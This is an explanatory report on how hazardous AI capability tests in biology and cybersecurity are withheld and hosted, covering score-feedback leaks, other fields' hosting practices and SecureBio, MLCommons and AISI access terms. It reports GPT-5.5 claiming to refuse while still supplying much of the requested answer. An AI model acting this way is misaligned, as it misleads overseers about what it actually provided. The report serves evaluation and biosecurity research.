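# Hosted and query-only access to withheld hazardous test sets

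## What a hosted, withheld test set is

Tests of dangerous AI capabilities measure whether a model could, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Each test is a list of questions or tasks with the correct answers. Most AI tests are public, so anyone can download them and check a developer's claims. Publishing a test of a dangerous capability is riskier, because its questions and answers could help someone who wants to do harm. One response is hosted evaluation, in which an organisation keeps the test private, runs other parties' models on it and returns only scores.

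A withheld test set is one whose items are not published, here because they are hazardous. Each item is a question or task together with its answer or grading rule, and all the answers and rules together form the answer key. The host holds the test set and does the scoring. The submitter is the outside party whose model or answers the host scores. A submitter has query-only access if it may request scores but may not read the items.

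### One submission from start to finish

Suppose a harmless test set has 200 items, such as "A recipe for 12 pancakes takes 300 grams of flour. How much do 20 pancakes take?" The correct answer, 500 grams, is in the answer key. A submitter brings its model to be scored on TIRA, a platform that has hosted text analysis competitions since 2012. *Evaluation-as-a-Service* (Hanbury, Müller et al., 2018) describes the steps. The submitter receives a virtual machine, a sealed-off computer inside the host's servers, and installs its software there. It can practise on training items whose answers it sees. For the real run, TIRA copies the whole machine into a closed environment without internet access, and the software receives the test items only there. TIRA saves the outputs and deletes the copy, so the submitter cannot retrieve any file the software wrote to disk.

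A grading program then compares the outputs with the key. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024), which describes a Microsoft Research system for private testing, gives the formula for accuracy. Each item *i* gets a mark *zᵢ* of 1 if the model's output matches the correct answer and 0 if it does not. With *t* items, accuracy is (*z₁* + … + *zₜ*)/*t*. If the model gets 142 of the 200 items right, the host reports 71%.

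### Two reasons to withhold

The hazard of such a test set lies mainly in its answer key. Bricman (2023) points out in *Hashmarks* that a bioterrorism test published with its correct answers would amount to a public "FAQ" on the subject.

Hosts of harmless tests have a different worry, called contamination, which also applies to hazardous tests. Developers train models on nearly all the text they can collect, and people copy new tests into code repositories, forums and other datasets. A model trained on the test items may recall the answers, in which case its score overstates its ability. Contamination can also happen without publication. Rajore and colleagues cite a survey of papers in which researchers may have passed test data to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 42% of cases, through interfaces that did not rule out training on users' text. The estimated total was 4.7 million samples from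 263 tests.

These two worries can call for opposite kinds of secrecy. To prevent contamination, Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, propose hiding the questions and publishing the answers. Their format replaces each question with part of the internal state that a model reaches after reading it. Another model could work from a translated version of that state but, they argue, could not learn from it, and an answer without its question would teach a model nothing. For a hazardous test, this would publish the answers, which are the more dangerous half. In Bricman's scheme, the questions appear in plain text and each answer appears only as a hash, a one-way scramble that lets anyone check a guess but lets nobody read the answer directly. This protects the answers if they are hard to guess, but the questions can still enter training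 data.

A hazardous test set also has to stay secret for longer than an ordinary one. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) proposes a sealed exam for language models, with every task released after scoring. The ARC Prize Foundation releases a new version of its ARC-AGI abstract puzzle tests roughly once a year, according to its *ARC Prize Verified*, to replace old tasks as they become more exposed. Both approaches work because the old puzzles are harmless when public. A hazardous answer is still dangerous after scoring, and writing new items does not undo a leak of the old ones.

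### Three arrangements, and who sees what

Hosts bring model and test together in three main ways, which differ in what travels between the parties: answers, a model or questions.

Under answer upload, the host gives out the questions and keeps the answer key. Submitters run their models on their own machines and send in only the outputs for grading. Competition organisers have often chosen this method because it requires little of them, as Hanbury and colleagues note. *DEP* (2026), a protocol for running many tests through one tool, also supports keeping the answers and the grading code on the test owner's server. For a hazardous test, though, answer upload is suitable only if the questions are safe for every submitter to read. The host also cannot tell whether the answers came from the named model, a stronger model or a person.

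Under model handover, the submitter sends the model to the host, which runs it, as TIRA does. The submitter never sees the questions, and the host knows exactly which software it tested. The host can test an open-weight model without the developer's help, because anyone can download its weights (the numbers that training produced). Companies with proprietary models usually refuse to share the weights. Rajore and colleagues describe a variant in which a third party trusted by both sides receives the model and the test, but that third party can then read both. Secure enclaves, processor modes that encrypt memory so that the machine's operator cannot read it, are meant to remove the need for that trust.

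Under host querying, the model stays with the submitter and the host sends it questions through an API, an interface through which one program calls another. This lets outsiders test a proprietary model without its weights. The host keeps the answer key, but every question reaches the submitter's servers, and the host has to trust the submitter not to train on it. ARC Prize Foundation sends what it calls a Semi-Private set to companies' APIs. It requires the companies to agree to retain no data, but acknowledges that some leakage is possible over time. It uses a separate Private set, open to a small number of trusted parties, for its prize competition. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists 120 tasks in each set for ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the test.

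Such agreements depend on the company's terms. In June 2026 Anthropic began retaining all prompts and outputs from its new model Claude Fable 5 for 30 days. ARC Prize Foundation then declined to run its verified tests on the model, as the newsletter article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that by default no employee can read the retained text. A small group of approved reviewers can read it when, for example, an automated system flags it for potential harm, and flagged text may be kept for more than 30 days. This risk is modest for abstract puzzles, but questions from a hazardous biology test resemble the material these systems are designed to flag, so they are more likely to be read by a person and kept longer. Anthropic has since introduced a temporary option without retention, but its *Covered Models* limits this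 to eligible customers' "own internal business applications", which does not obviously cover an outside host.

Filters on the public API also distort the measurement. Vals AI, a testing company, found that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. If a host scores those refusals as wrong answers, the result mostly measures the filter rather than the model behind it. SecureBio, an independent organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, therefore asks developers for versions without safety filters or safety training.

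| Arrangement | Who sees the questions | Who sees the key | Who sees the weights | Who sees the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer upload | Host and every submitter | Host | Submitter | Submitter and host |
| Model handover | Host | Host | Submitter and host | Host |
| Host querying | Host and the submitter's servers | Host | Submitter | Host and the submitter's servers |

All three arrangements keep the answer key with the host. Only model handover also keeps the questions from the submitter, but it requires a company to hand over its weights. That trade-off matters most when a question reveals hazardous information by itself, for instance by naming a method that works and asking for one missing detail.

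### What the host sends back

Score feedback is everything the host returns after a run. The minimum is a pass or fail. A host can also return one overall score, a score for each subject, or the full list of marks *z₁* to *zₜ*. The full list is risky if the submitter also has the questions and its own outputs, because each answer marked correct is then an entry from the answer key. The submitter has both under answer upload and may have both under host querying. After a model handover, the same list reveals much less because the submitter does not know the questions.

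SecureBio reports only overall summary statistics, so that developers cannot pick out particular tasks and optimise for them, and it does not share solutions or scoring information with the firms whose models it tests. A 2015 document-search contest at the Text Retrieval Conference, a long-running series of such competitions, was similarly strict with its most sensitive data. Hanbury and colleagues report that entrants learned only how many relevant documents their software had found by each point in its search. A total reveals less than a list of results, but Bricman observes that it can still reveal information about individual answers, because a submitter can change one answer, resubmit and see whether the total changes.

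Hosts disclose much more when the items are harmless. ARC Prize Foundation, for example, posts model outputs, costs and per-task scores for its public tasks. A host of hazardous items could not let the public inspect runs in such detail without revealing the test.

### Hosted access and vetted sharing

The owners of many hazardous test sets that are "available on request" give the dataset itself to people they have checked, rather than hosting it. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tests whether language models can assist with harmful biology, and distributes its prompts as a gated dataset, with each request reviewed individually. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) publishes two example evaluations and keeps the full set of 107 under restricted access. Governments can be recipients too. SecureBio (2026) announced that it would supply the European Commission's AI Office with ready-made biological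 evaluations, including its Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions on practical laboratory virology.

A vetted recipient can read the items, find errors in them and run the test with its own settings. It can also copy the items or have them stolen, and after delivery the owner has little beyond a contract to prevent that. Query-only access keeps the items in one place, but users can't make those checks. The same test can be offered both ways. The Commission is to receive a virology test that is also used for SecureBio's public dashboard, where everyone else sees scores computed through a single standard procedure.

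A test can also be secret from the public but open to one of the companies it measures. Epoch AI, a research organisation, wrote 300 advanced mathematics problems for FrontierMath, a test commissioned by OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI owns the questions and has access to the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set, a portion kept back as a check. A test labelled "private" on a leaderboard may therefore still be accessible to some of the developers whose models it ranks. SecureBio also keeps holdout sets, and regularly compares models' performance on them with performance on the rest of the test. If the comparison runs through a developer's API, the holdout questions reach the developer's servers too, and they are no longer a reserve set in the strict sense, which contains only items that no model has yet processed.

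### Repeating a score and replicating it

Repeating a result means rerunning the same model on the same items, while replicating it means testing the same claim with new items, graders or methods. The host can repeat a run for as long as it has the model, which may be years after a model handover. By the time of Hanbury and colleagues' survey, the organisers of PAN, a series of text-forensics competitions on TIRA, had collected more than 150 pieces of submitted software and could rerun them on new data. If the host only queried the company's model, it can repeat the run only while the company still offers the same model with the same filters. Outsiders with query-only access can ask for a rerun but cannot carry one out, and Al-Lawati and colleagues consider this barrier to independent verification the main drawback of private testing.

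Repeating a test can expose mistakes in how it was run, but any faults in the items remain. Cruz and Aji describe two cases involving GSM8k, a public set of school arithmetic problems. In the first, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors on the original items, but after other researchers cleaned up faulty items, Llama made eight times as many errors as Claude. Repeating the original test would have confirmed the tie. In the second, researchers wrote GSM1k, a new set of problems in the same style, and some models' accuracy fell by up to 13%, a sign that they had overfitted to the published problems.

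Anyone writing a new test set in the style of an old one needs to know what the old one looks like, because even small differences in format can matter. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) shows that scores on the Virology Capabilities Test change when the format switches from choosing a single answer to marking several. The paper recommends that a report on a non-public test include at least one example item, with the dangerous details blacked out if necessary. Outsiders can learn from a single example what kind of task the model faced, but not whether the other items are sound.

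The value of a hosted score therefore depends on who the host is and what reason submitters and the public have to trust it, how much the runs and returned scores reveal about the test items, and how far outsiders can replicate a result without reading the test.

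## Case histories of hosted evaluation in other fields

Hosted evaluation is older than tests of dangerous AI capabilities. Researchers in text search, medical imaging and face recognition wanted to compare programs on data they could not hand out, such as patients' scans, copyrighted music and police photographs, so they asked developers to send in their programs.

### Moving the programs instead of the data

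Most computer science competitions have used answer upload, in which organizers send the test data to participants. Hopfgartner, Hanbury and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation-as-a-Service for the Computational Sciences*, trace the practice to the 1960s, when researchers at the Cranfield College of Aeronautics first tried it for document search. Kaggle, a commercial platform for data science contests, still worked this way when they wrote.

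In *EaaS*, Müller and Hanbury describe how twelve researchers met in Sierre, Switzerland, in early 2015 to compare projects that kept data on central machines and had participants either submit programs or reach the data through an API. The researchers called this approach, which follows the principle of "algorithms-to-data", evaluation-as-a-service.

Hanbury and colleagues give three reasons for keeping data in one place. Some collections are too large to download, and organisers were mailing them on hard disks. Others change so quickly that a fixed copy is soon out of date. The third reason is confidentiality or legal restriction. Twitter's terms forbade anyone to redistribute tweets, and researchers lost access to search logs after a scandal over those AOL released in 2006. The law generally lets hospitals share anonymised records, but only software can anonymise them at large scale, and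 the data's owners usually do not trust it. A hazardous test set is small and changes slowly, so only the third reason applies to it.

Hosting can be technically simple. MIREX, a yearly contest begun in 2005 for software that analyses music, could not distribute its recordings because of copyright. Participants instead uploaded their programs, and the principal organiser ran them by hand on a single collection. Each program had to accept commands in a set format and come with details of the other software it needed.

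The organisers of a search contest on Twitter data used a lighter form of control. In 2011 and 2012 they gave participants tweet IDs and a program to download the tweets, so every participant had a copy. From 2013, participants could only search a central collection through an API. They no longer had the raw collection, but they still saw whatever their searches returned, so this method would not protect hazardous items.

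### Hospital data

The European Commission funded VISCERAL, a series of contests for software that outlines organs, detects lesions or finds similar cases in three-dimensional medical scans. Each participant received a virtual machine on Microsoft's Azure cloud with a small set of training scans, and installed its program there. At the deadline the organisers took over the machine, shut the participant out, closed all communication and connected the machine to the test scans. Müller and Hanbury point out that even a program written to send data out could not have done so.

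Participants received performance measures and chose whether to publish them on a leaderboard. The first two organ-outlining contests had a fixed deadline, while the third accepted programs at any time and scored them almost automatically.

The organisers kept 15 working organ-outlining programs, ran them on scans that no radiologist had labelled, and merged the results. Müller and Hanbury report that the merged outlines were much better than those of any single program and, for most organs, good enough to serve as training data. They also suggest that radiologists label only the scans on which the programs disagree most. A host of a hazardous test could similarly use stored models to find items whose answers experts should check again.

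Participants were less happy with the arrangement. Some told the VISCERAL organisers they felt a loss of control because they could not look at the data or check their first results by eye. If a program failed on the test scans in a way it had not on the training scans, its developer might find out only after the contest. Hanbury and colleagues also list practical problems. MATLAB, a common research program, usually has to contact a licence server, which a closed environment blocks. Some programs needed graphics processors that the virtual machines lacked. Participants also left machines running idle, which added to the bill.

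Funding was a longer-term problem, because a research grant ends after a few years but someone has to keep paying for storage and computing to keep the test available. Hanbury and colleagues expected this to require a partnership between public funders and companies.

DREAM, a series of biomedical contests, originally had participants download data and later began moving to the cloud. Its Mammography challenge used a cloud environment to open what Müller and Hanbury call an unprecedented amount of data to researchers. The challenge ran in several phases, and in the later ones the groups with the best earlier results worked together to improve on them. Such phases help when the aim is better software, but on a hazardous test they would also give developers several rounds of scores to learn from.

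MedPerf is a platform for testing medical AI, run by MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes its benchmarking as federated. Private data never leave the institution that holds them, so the model has to be sent to each site. If several owners of hazardous test items worked this way, a theft at one site would expose only that site's items, but the developer would have to trust every site with its model. MedPerf has also run encrypted imaging models in a secure enclave on Google's cloud, which reduces the need for that trust.

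### The work of running other people's programs

The Conference on Natural Language Learning (CoNLL) has held a yearly contest since 1999. For years the organisers did not collect the participants' programs, which became hard to obtain as their authors changed jobs. CoNLL therefore switched in 2015 to TIRA, the platform whose closed runs are described in the previous section. Hanbury and colleagues report that 16 teams submitted software and conclude that the change did not reduce participation.

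The 2015 task was to find how parts of a text relate to each other, for example whether "when" introduces a condition. A team from Concordia University in Montreal wrote its program in about three person-months. According to *The CLaC Discourse Parser at CoNLL-2015* (2017), the program came sixth, with an F₁ score of 17.3 on the hidden test data. F₁ combines the share of true relations that a program finds with the share of its findings that are correct.

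*TIRA Integrated Research Architecture* (Potthast, Gollub and colleagues, 2019) explains that a malicious program could print the test items in place of its answers, so TIRA hides the outputs of test runs from participants and replaces the scores with "XXX" until an organiser releases them. At first, TIRA also hides the running time and output size. Organisers can block error messages or limit them to, for example, the last 100 characters. *Organizing Tasks*, TIRA's guide for organisers, says that an administrator releases test results by hand after checking that they leak nothing confidential.

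Potthast and colleagues acknowledge that these measures may not be enough for all data. The closed environment is only as secure as the operating system and virtual machine software beneath it. They also warn that even a very narrow channel can carry vital information, so anyone hosting extremely sensitive data may have to return no feedback at all. For instance, a program could finish early whenever a test item contained a certain word, and its running time would reveal something about the test data. They add that organisers must keep the number of runs on that data small.

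Withholding test data makes it harder to fix the programs being evaluated. In a 2013 contest, before participants could manage their own runs, the organisers and participants exchanged 1,493 emails to get 58 programs working, about 26 per program. TIRA then let participants test their programs on training data and fix most errors themselves. Participants still need an organiser's help with errors that appear only on the test data, and these repairs take longer the less the participant can see.

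The archive of old programs was also harder to use than the organisers had hoped. *The Information Retrieval Experiment Platform* (Fröbe, Reimer and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers reran TIRA's stored software at scale only once. Many programs failed on small differences in data format, and someone had to fix them by hand inside the virtual machines. The paper also describes a separate effort to preserve seven search systems. Four years later, only one reproduced its results without repairs, and two more did so after changes to their code. A host that wants to reproduce a score years later has to maintain the software as well as store it.

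TIRA's developers have since rebuilt it around Docker images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. Fröbe and colleagues report that the new version served two language contests in 2023, in which 71 of 170 registered teams submitted 647 runs. The other 99 teams may have dropped out for reasons unrelated to TIRA, so the figures do not show whether submitting software deterred them.

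### Face recognition at NIST

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, runs the largest of these hosted tests. Developers send it compiled face recognition software, and NIST runs the software on photographs it does not release. The trade publication Biometric Update, in *What is the FRVT*, counted 814 submissions from 296 developers since 2017 to one part of the programme, which tests whether two photographs show the same person. For a study of differences between demographic groups, NIST processed 18.3 million images of 8.5 million people, including police booking photographs and pictures from visa applications and border crossings.

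Participation in NIST's face recognition tests is free. To enter a 2024 test on video, developers sign an agreement, make their software work with NIST's published interface, check it with a validation package and send it in encrypted form (NIST, *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024*, 2024). Validation shows whether the software gives identical outputs on NIST's machines and on the developer's (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, 2019). The images for this step need not resemble the real test images, so developers can find installation errors without learning what is in the test.

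If the software crashes later, NIST stops the test, emails the developer any diagnostic information it has and asks for a corrected version. After repeated failures, it may tell the developer to review the software thoroughly and resubmit it later. The software must not contact a server or read anything outside the computer's main memory unless the interface allows it. If NIST detects an attempt to break this rule, for example to copy the test data, it stops all tests for that organisation, deletes all its reports and may make the violation public.

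Grother and colleagues allow each developer one submission every four months, unless a particular test has its own rule. They set this limit to save computing time and to slow down developers who would tune their software to the test data. The programme's successor, which started in July 2023, allows one submission every three months, according to Neurotechnology, a participating company. With these limits, a developer gets only three or four scored submissions a year.

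After each evaluation, NIST publishes error rates for whole datasets, for particular groups of people and for each type of image, along with speed and memory use. Under NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), the reports name the developer. NIST can publish this much because an error rate over millions of photographs reveals very little about any one of them. Results from a hazardous test with a few hundred items would reveal much more about each item, especially if the host also reported results for small groups of items.

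One NIST project is a closer parallel to hazardous test sets, because its test data were illegal to possess. *CHEXIA-FACE Concept, Evaluation Plan and API* (Grother and Ngan, 2016) describes a planned test of face recognition on seized images of child sexual abuse, in which police wanted to identify victims and suspects. The US Department of Homeland Security sponsored the test, and developers anywhere in the world could take part for free. Only NIST employees would run the developers' software, and only on NIST machines.

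The plan had three rounds, and developers would receive each round's results before submitting a revised program for the next. Each developer would get a "score-card" with its own results and those of the other programs, without the other developers' names. NIST would publish a report after the last round. Unlike the main programme, this test allowed anonymous participation.

Developers also had to prepare for images that they could not lawfully see. Grother and Ngan therefore described the smallest image size, the distance between the eyes in pixels, the approximate ages, and the angles, shadows and obstructions that would make faces hard to recognise. The 2019 FAQ adds that some of the images resemble ordinary "wild" photographs, which developers can collect from social media. The host of a hazardous test could likewise describe the subject, length and format of its items and offer harmless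 ones for practice. The 2016 document is a plan, so it does not show how well this preparation worked.

### ARC Prize's three levels of exposure

The ARC Prize Foundation divides its puzzles into public, Semi-Private and Private sets, which lets it test proprietary models through their APIs without exposing every hidden task to the models' developers. If the Semi-Private tasks leak, scores on them become unreliable, but the Private tasks can still provide a sound test.

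A hazardous test set could use the same division, with harmless practice items in place of the public tasks. The middle level would be harder to justify, because a host cannot fix the leak of a hazardous item by replacing it, as it could with a puzzle.

### What carries over to hazardous tests

Several of these hosts' rules would work for hazardous tests with little change. A host can check the software on harmless items before the real run, block outside communication, limit how often developers submit, and have a person review results before release. NIST's record also shows that hundreds of developers will accept long waits and strict rules to get a score.

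AI developers may have less reason to take part than face recognition companies, which can use a good NIST result to win customers. A high score on a bioweapons test is bad publicity. Hanbury and colleagues note that even in ordinary contests, some well-known groups enter only when they expect to do very well, because a poor result could hurt their reputation. The anonymity that NIST offered in its test on abuse images might help, but then the public could not tell which model had the dangerous capability.

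Developers of the most advanced AI models are also more protective of their systems. VISCERAL, TIRA and NIST all depended on developers handing over their software. The 2015 document-search contest discussed earlier tried to reassure participants by making its closed environment a black box, so that others could not easily reverse-engineer their systems. Such assurances have not been enough for the most advanced models. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which a developer gave an outside evaluator an unencrypted copy of such a model's weights to protect a benchmark.

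The harm from a leak is different too. Müller and Hanbury argue that the main risk with medical data is that someone could identify patients by matching the data with other databases. A single anonymous scan may therefore reveal little. If a face recognition photograph leaks, the person in it may lose some privacy and developers may gain an unfair advantage, but NIST can remove it from the test. One hazardous item with its answer, however, may contain everything someone needs to do harm. Small leaks that these hosts could tolerate, such as 100 characters of error text, could be serious for a hazardous test. The hosts' data were also mostly of little use to an attacker, so their records are weak evidence of how their security would hold up against someone determined to steal a weapons-related test.

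The host of a hazardous test set also needs to protect the outputs, because a language model's correct answers to hazardous questions contain the dangerous information. VISCERAL and NIST had to guard mainly the input data, since an outline of a kidney or a match between two photographs is harmless. The host would have to store the model's answers as securely as the answer key, and the organiser who checks outputs for leaks, as on TIRA, would need permission to read them.

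## How outsiders reach withheld hazardous test sets today

Face recognition companies can send their software to NIST under published rules and get a score back. As of October 2026, no hazardous AI test set appears to have a similar open submission portal. Outsiders who want to know how a model performs on such a test set can ask the owner for a copy and run it themselves, ask the owner to test the model, or rely on results from a government institute or the model's developer.

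Most of the tests whose owners have described their access terms are about biology, and many of those belong to SecureBio.

### Asking the owner for a copy

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions, many of them about why a laboratory experiment has failed. The questions cover methods that could be misused, but SecureBio excluded overtly hazardous material. A leak of VCT would therefore probably do less harm than a leak of SecureBio's tests on particular dangerous pathogens.

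SecureBio has published a paper about VCT and many models' scores, but it shares the full set only with certain groups. Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* lists these groups as safety teams, regulatory bodies and academic researchers who work on AI and biology. The list does not include journalists or independent programmers, for example. The Forum, an association of leading AI developers, supported the test through its AI Safety Fund.

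In an undated notice, SecureBio told people writing questions for one of its laboratory tests that the test would not be open access. It reserved the right to publish none of the test, publish part of it, or grant access depending on the request.

SecureBio's form for a related dataset gives an idea of what such a request involves. The dataset is a collection of biology papers for testing "unlearning" (removing hazardous knowledge from a model). SecureBio asks applicants for their institutional affiliations and for the name and affiliation of every collaborator who may see the data. Applicants also agree not to share the dataset without permission. SecureBio tells them to email if the data have not arrived within 24 hours, so the checks are probably brief. These safeguards may be enough for a collection of papers, but a hazardous test with its answers would need more.

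American owners may also face legal limits on sharing. The legal publication Lawfare describes US export controls as an unexpected obstacle to biosecurity testing, because many leading experts are citizens of other countries. The controls can apply when an American organisation shares certain biological information with a foreign expert, even one working in San Francisco. SecureBio is based in Massachusetts, so these rules could affect which foreign researchers may receive its more sensitive items. Query-only access might avoid part of this problem.

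SecureBio shares a second test, BioTIER, in a similar way. BioTIER measures whether models refuse dangerous biology questions and answer harmless ones. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* divides its 542 prompts into three groups:

- 249 prompts on the most dangerous information, which models should refuse for everyone.
- 149 prompts on research that could be misused, which models should answer only for verified researchers.
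- 144 harmless prompts, some of them close to dangerous topics, which models should always answer.

SecureBio publishes refusal rates and gives the prompts to AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers who apply. The answer key is harmless because it records only whether a model should refuse. The prompts are more sensitive because together they show which topics experts consider most dangerous. Sharing them with developers could also make the scores less reliable, because a developer could train its model to refuse these particular prompts, which would raise the model's score more than its general caution.

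### Tests that are partly published or still under review

The consultancies Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group wrote the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark, which has about 1,000 prompts. In an undated update, the Frontier Model Forum described the dataset, its software and the accompanying papers as "forthcoming, pending an information hazard review", a check on whether publication could help an attacker. The papers have since appeared, but it is unclear who is allowed to obtain the prompts.

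The papers describe how the test works. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, divide a biological attack into broad categories of activity, then into smaller elements and individual tasks. For each task they write questions an attacker might ask and turn them into prompts for a model. The test covers laboratory work and non-biological matters such as secrecy. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, piloted the prompts on one frontier model and had people judge the answers. They concluded that the test was a workable way to assess risk, though results from one model are limited evidence for that.

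Ackerman and colleagues point out that a model might fail 75% of a test's questions on practical know-how, yet answer the 25% that together explain how to carry out one weapons-related task. A host that returned only the overall score of 25% would make the model look safer than it is and leave out information that a risk assessment needs. Results for each task would expose the problem, but they would also tell a submitter more about the questions.

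Another SecureBio test, ABC-Bench, is mostly public. It measures how well AI agents, which are models that can use software tools, carry out steps in working with DNA. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) describe all three tasks and how they are scored, but leave out the prompt for the most dangerous one, Screening Evasion. It tests whether an agent can disguise DNA sequences from the safety checks that suppliers run on orders. Outsiders can therefore learn what the task measures without getting its exact wording.

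The paper reports that all eight models beat the median human expert on all three tasks. But three refused every Screening Evasion question and a fourth refused more than 90%, so the claim can't be checked for those four models on the withheld task. SecureBio had worded the prompt to conceal its purpose, but these models still detected the danger.

### Having SecureBio run the model

SecureBio keeps some of its tests entirely private. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) lists three: World Class Biology, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. The last covers laboratory work on pathogens that a panel of experts considered especially open to misuse. Outsiders see only a description of each test and the scores.

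Most of those scores appear on SecureBio's public dashboard, which covers more than three years, more than a dozen measures, and models from nine companies. SecureBio also combines results into a Bio Capabilities Index, using the same method as Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities. Good Ventures' *SecureBio* records a grant of $18,550 in March 2025 to help create the dashboard.

Readers can easily compare well-known models on the dashboard, but SecureBio chooses which models to test. A university group that had adapted an open-weight model could ask SecureBio to include it, but SecureBio has no public submission form and publishes no waiting time or submission budget.

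SecureBio publishes more detail when it tests a model before release. OpenAI gave it access to two versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the API's biological content filter turned off. SecureBio ran its question-and-answer tests on the later version:

| Test | Subject | Score | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology | 52.0% | None |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Common laboratory methods | 56.2% | None |
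| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Work on high-concern pathogens | 64.7% | 0.1% |
| World Class Biology | Rare expert knowledge | 53.2% | 4.9% |

According to SecureBio, the model outscored all the human experts on the first three tests. On World Class Biology, one expert did better but answered only two questions. Experts often answered only part of a test, so the comparison is approximate.

Comparisons between models can also mislead when some of them refuse many questions. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of a model's corrected score. On the pathogen test, Claude Opus 4 had a higher corrected score than GPT-5.5, but it refused more than 90% of the questions, so the two scores cover very different sets of questions. SecureBio marks such results on its charts, but outsiders cannot check whether the questions Claude answered were easier than the rest.

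SecureBio also read the records of the runs on ABLE, its test of how well agents use AI tools to redesign proteins. It found that GPT-5.5 often said it would not help and then gave much of the answer anyway, which the scores alone would not have shown. On one planning task, the model refused in every run but still earned points by proposing an "alternative" that met many of the test's criteria. SecureBio published an example with the dangerous details replaced by general descriptions in square brackets. A host could use the same method to illustrate a finding without releasing the test item behind it.

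Three SecureBio biologists also spent about 22 hours questioning the two versions by hand. They found that the models usually withheld practical details, but harmless-sounding explanations sometimes weakened the refusals. SecureBio did not test systematically how easily a determined user could get around the safeguards.

A result of this kind should include the test date as well as the model name. In the three months when SecureBio was finishing its BioTIER paper, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30% after Google added filters to its API. GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 refused less, and Claude Opus 4.8 barely changed. An outsider who ran the test a few months later could get a different score even if neither party made a mistake.

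### Submitting a model to AILuminate

AILuminate, a safety test from MLCommons, the consortium behind the medical platform MedPerf, comes closest to an open submission process. It covers twelve categories of harmful content, including fraud, suicide, and indiscriminate weapons such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

AILuminate measures whether a chatbot gives unacceptable answers, not how much it knows. A chatbot with expert knowledge of biological weapons could pass by refusing to discuss them, so AILuminate cannot replace a test like VCT. Its prompts are probably less hazardous than many of VCT's questions, because they mostly ask for help and contain little technical information. MLCommons can therefore publish some of them.

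*AILuminate* (2025) describes two sets of 12,000 English prompts, drawn at random from the same pool, with 1,000 for each category. MLCommons handles them differently:

- **Practice prompts** are for developers to find and fix problems. MLCommons publishes 1,200 of them and provides the rest on request.
- **Official prompts** are for the final grade. MLCommons keeps them confidential so that developers cannot train on them.
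- **Reserve prompts** are extra items that MLCommons can rotate into the official set. It compares results on them with the rest to look for overfitting.

MLCommons' descriptions of these sets conflict. Its main AILuminate page describes all 12,000 practice prompts as public, but according to the paper, 10% are. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes the 1,200 public prompts as a sample of the official test, which would mean that a tenth of the secret set was public. That is probably an error, because both the paper and the announcement of the prompts' release describe them as part of the practice set. For a hazardous test, uncertainty about whether secret prompts had been published would be serious.

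A developer can run the practice prompts on its own machines and grade the answers with a free program. It can then take an online practice test, which uses the same private grading system as the official test. For the official test, it contacts MLCommons and makes its chatbot reachable through an API or a hosting service. The official test uses host querying, in which MLCommons' cloud service sends the prompts one at a time and collects the answers.

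MLCommons also keeps secret which AI models grade the answers. If developers had the grading system, they could use it to block every answer it marked as unacceptable before the user saw it, and get a perfect score without making the chatbot itself safer. The online practice test may weaken this protection a little, because it lets developers learn how the private system judges answers to prompts they already have.

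The public sees an overall grade and a grade for each category, both based on comparing a chatbot with a reference system. A chatbot is graded "Poor" if it gives more than three times as many unacceptable answers as the reference, and "Very Good" if it gives less than half as many. An "Excellent" grade requires that no more than about 0.1% of its answers be unacceptable. Broad grades reveal less about individual prompts than exact percentages would, but they can hide large differences between chatbots with the same grade.

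MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* forbid anyone to publish unofficial results, including those from the practice tests, or to compare official grades with results from other tests. These rules stop companies from advertising a practice score as if it were official, but they also stop critics from publishing evidence that a chatbot does much worse on the practice prompts than its official grade suggests.

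MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that 109 models have been tested with the AILuminate family of benchmarks, which now includes tests in French and Chinese and tests of resistance to manipulation. A developer still has to fill in an inquiry form and arrange the official test with MLCommons, and cannot get a score by uploading a model to a public page.

### Relying on government tests

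Governments also test models on questions they do not publish. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has written its own Chemistry QA and Biology QA sets, which cover general knowledge, experiment design and laboratory techniques. It publishes charts comparing models with people who have a PhD or similar experience. A model first outscored the biology experts in 2024, and later models have beaten them by a wide margin.

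Outsiders have trouble checking even simple details of these results. AISI's text gives the biology experts' average as 40–50%, but the note under its chart gives 38% for biology and 48% for chemistry. The newest models score well above either biology figure, so the discrepancy hardly affects the main finding. But outsiders don't have the items or the experts' answers, so they can only ask AISI which number is right.

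AISI does not always link its results to particular models. Its first trends report drew on tests of more than 30 models since November 2023, and according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, it aggregates the results to show general trends. Policymakers can use these to see how fast the technology is advancing, but a company choosing between two models needs separate scores.

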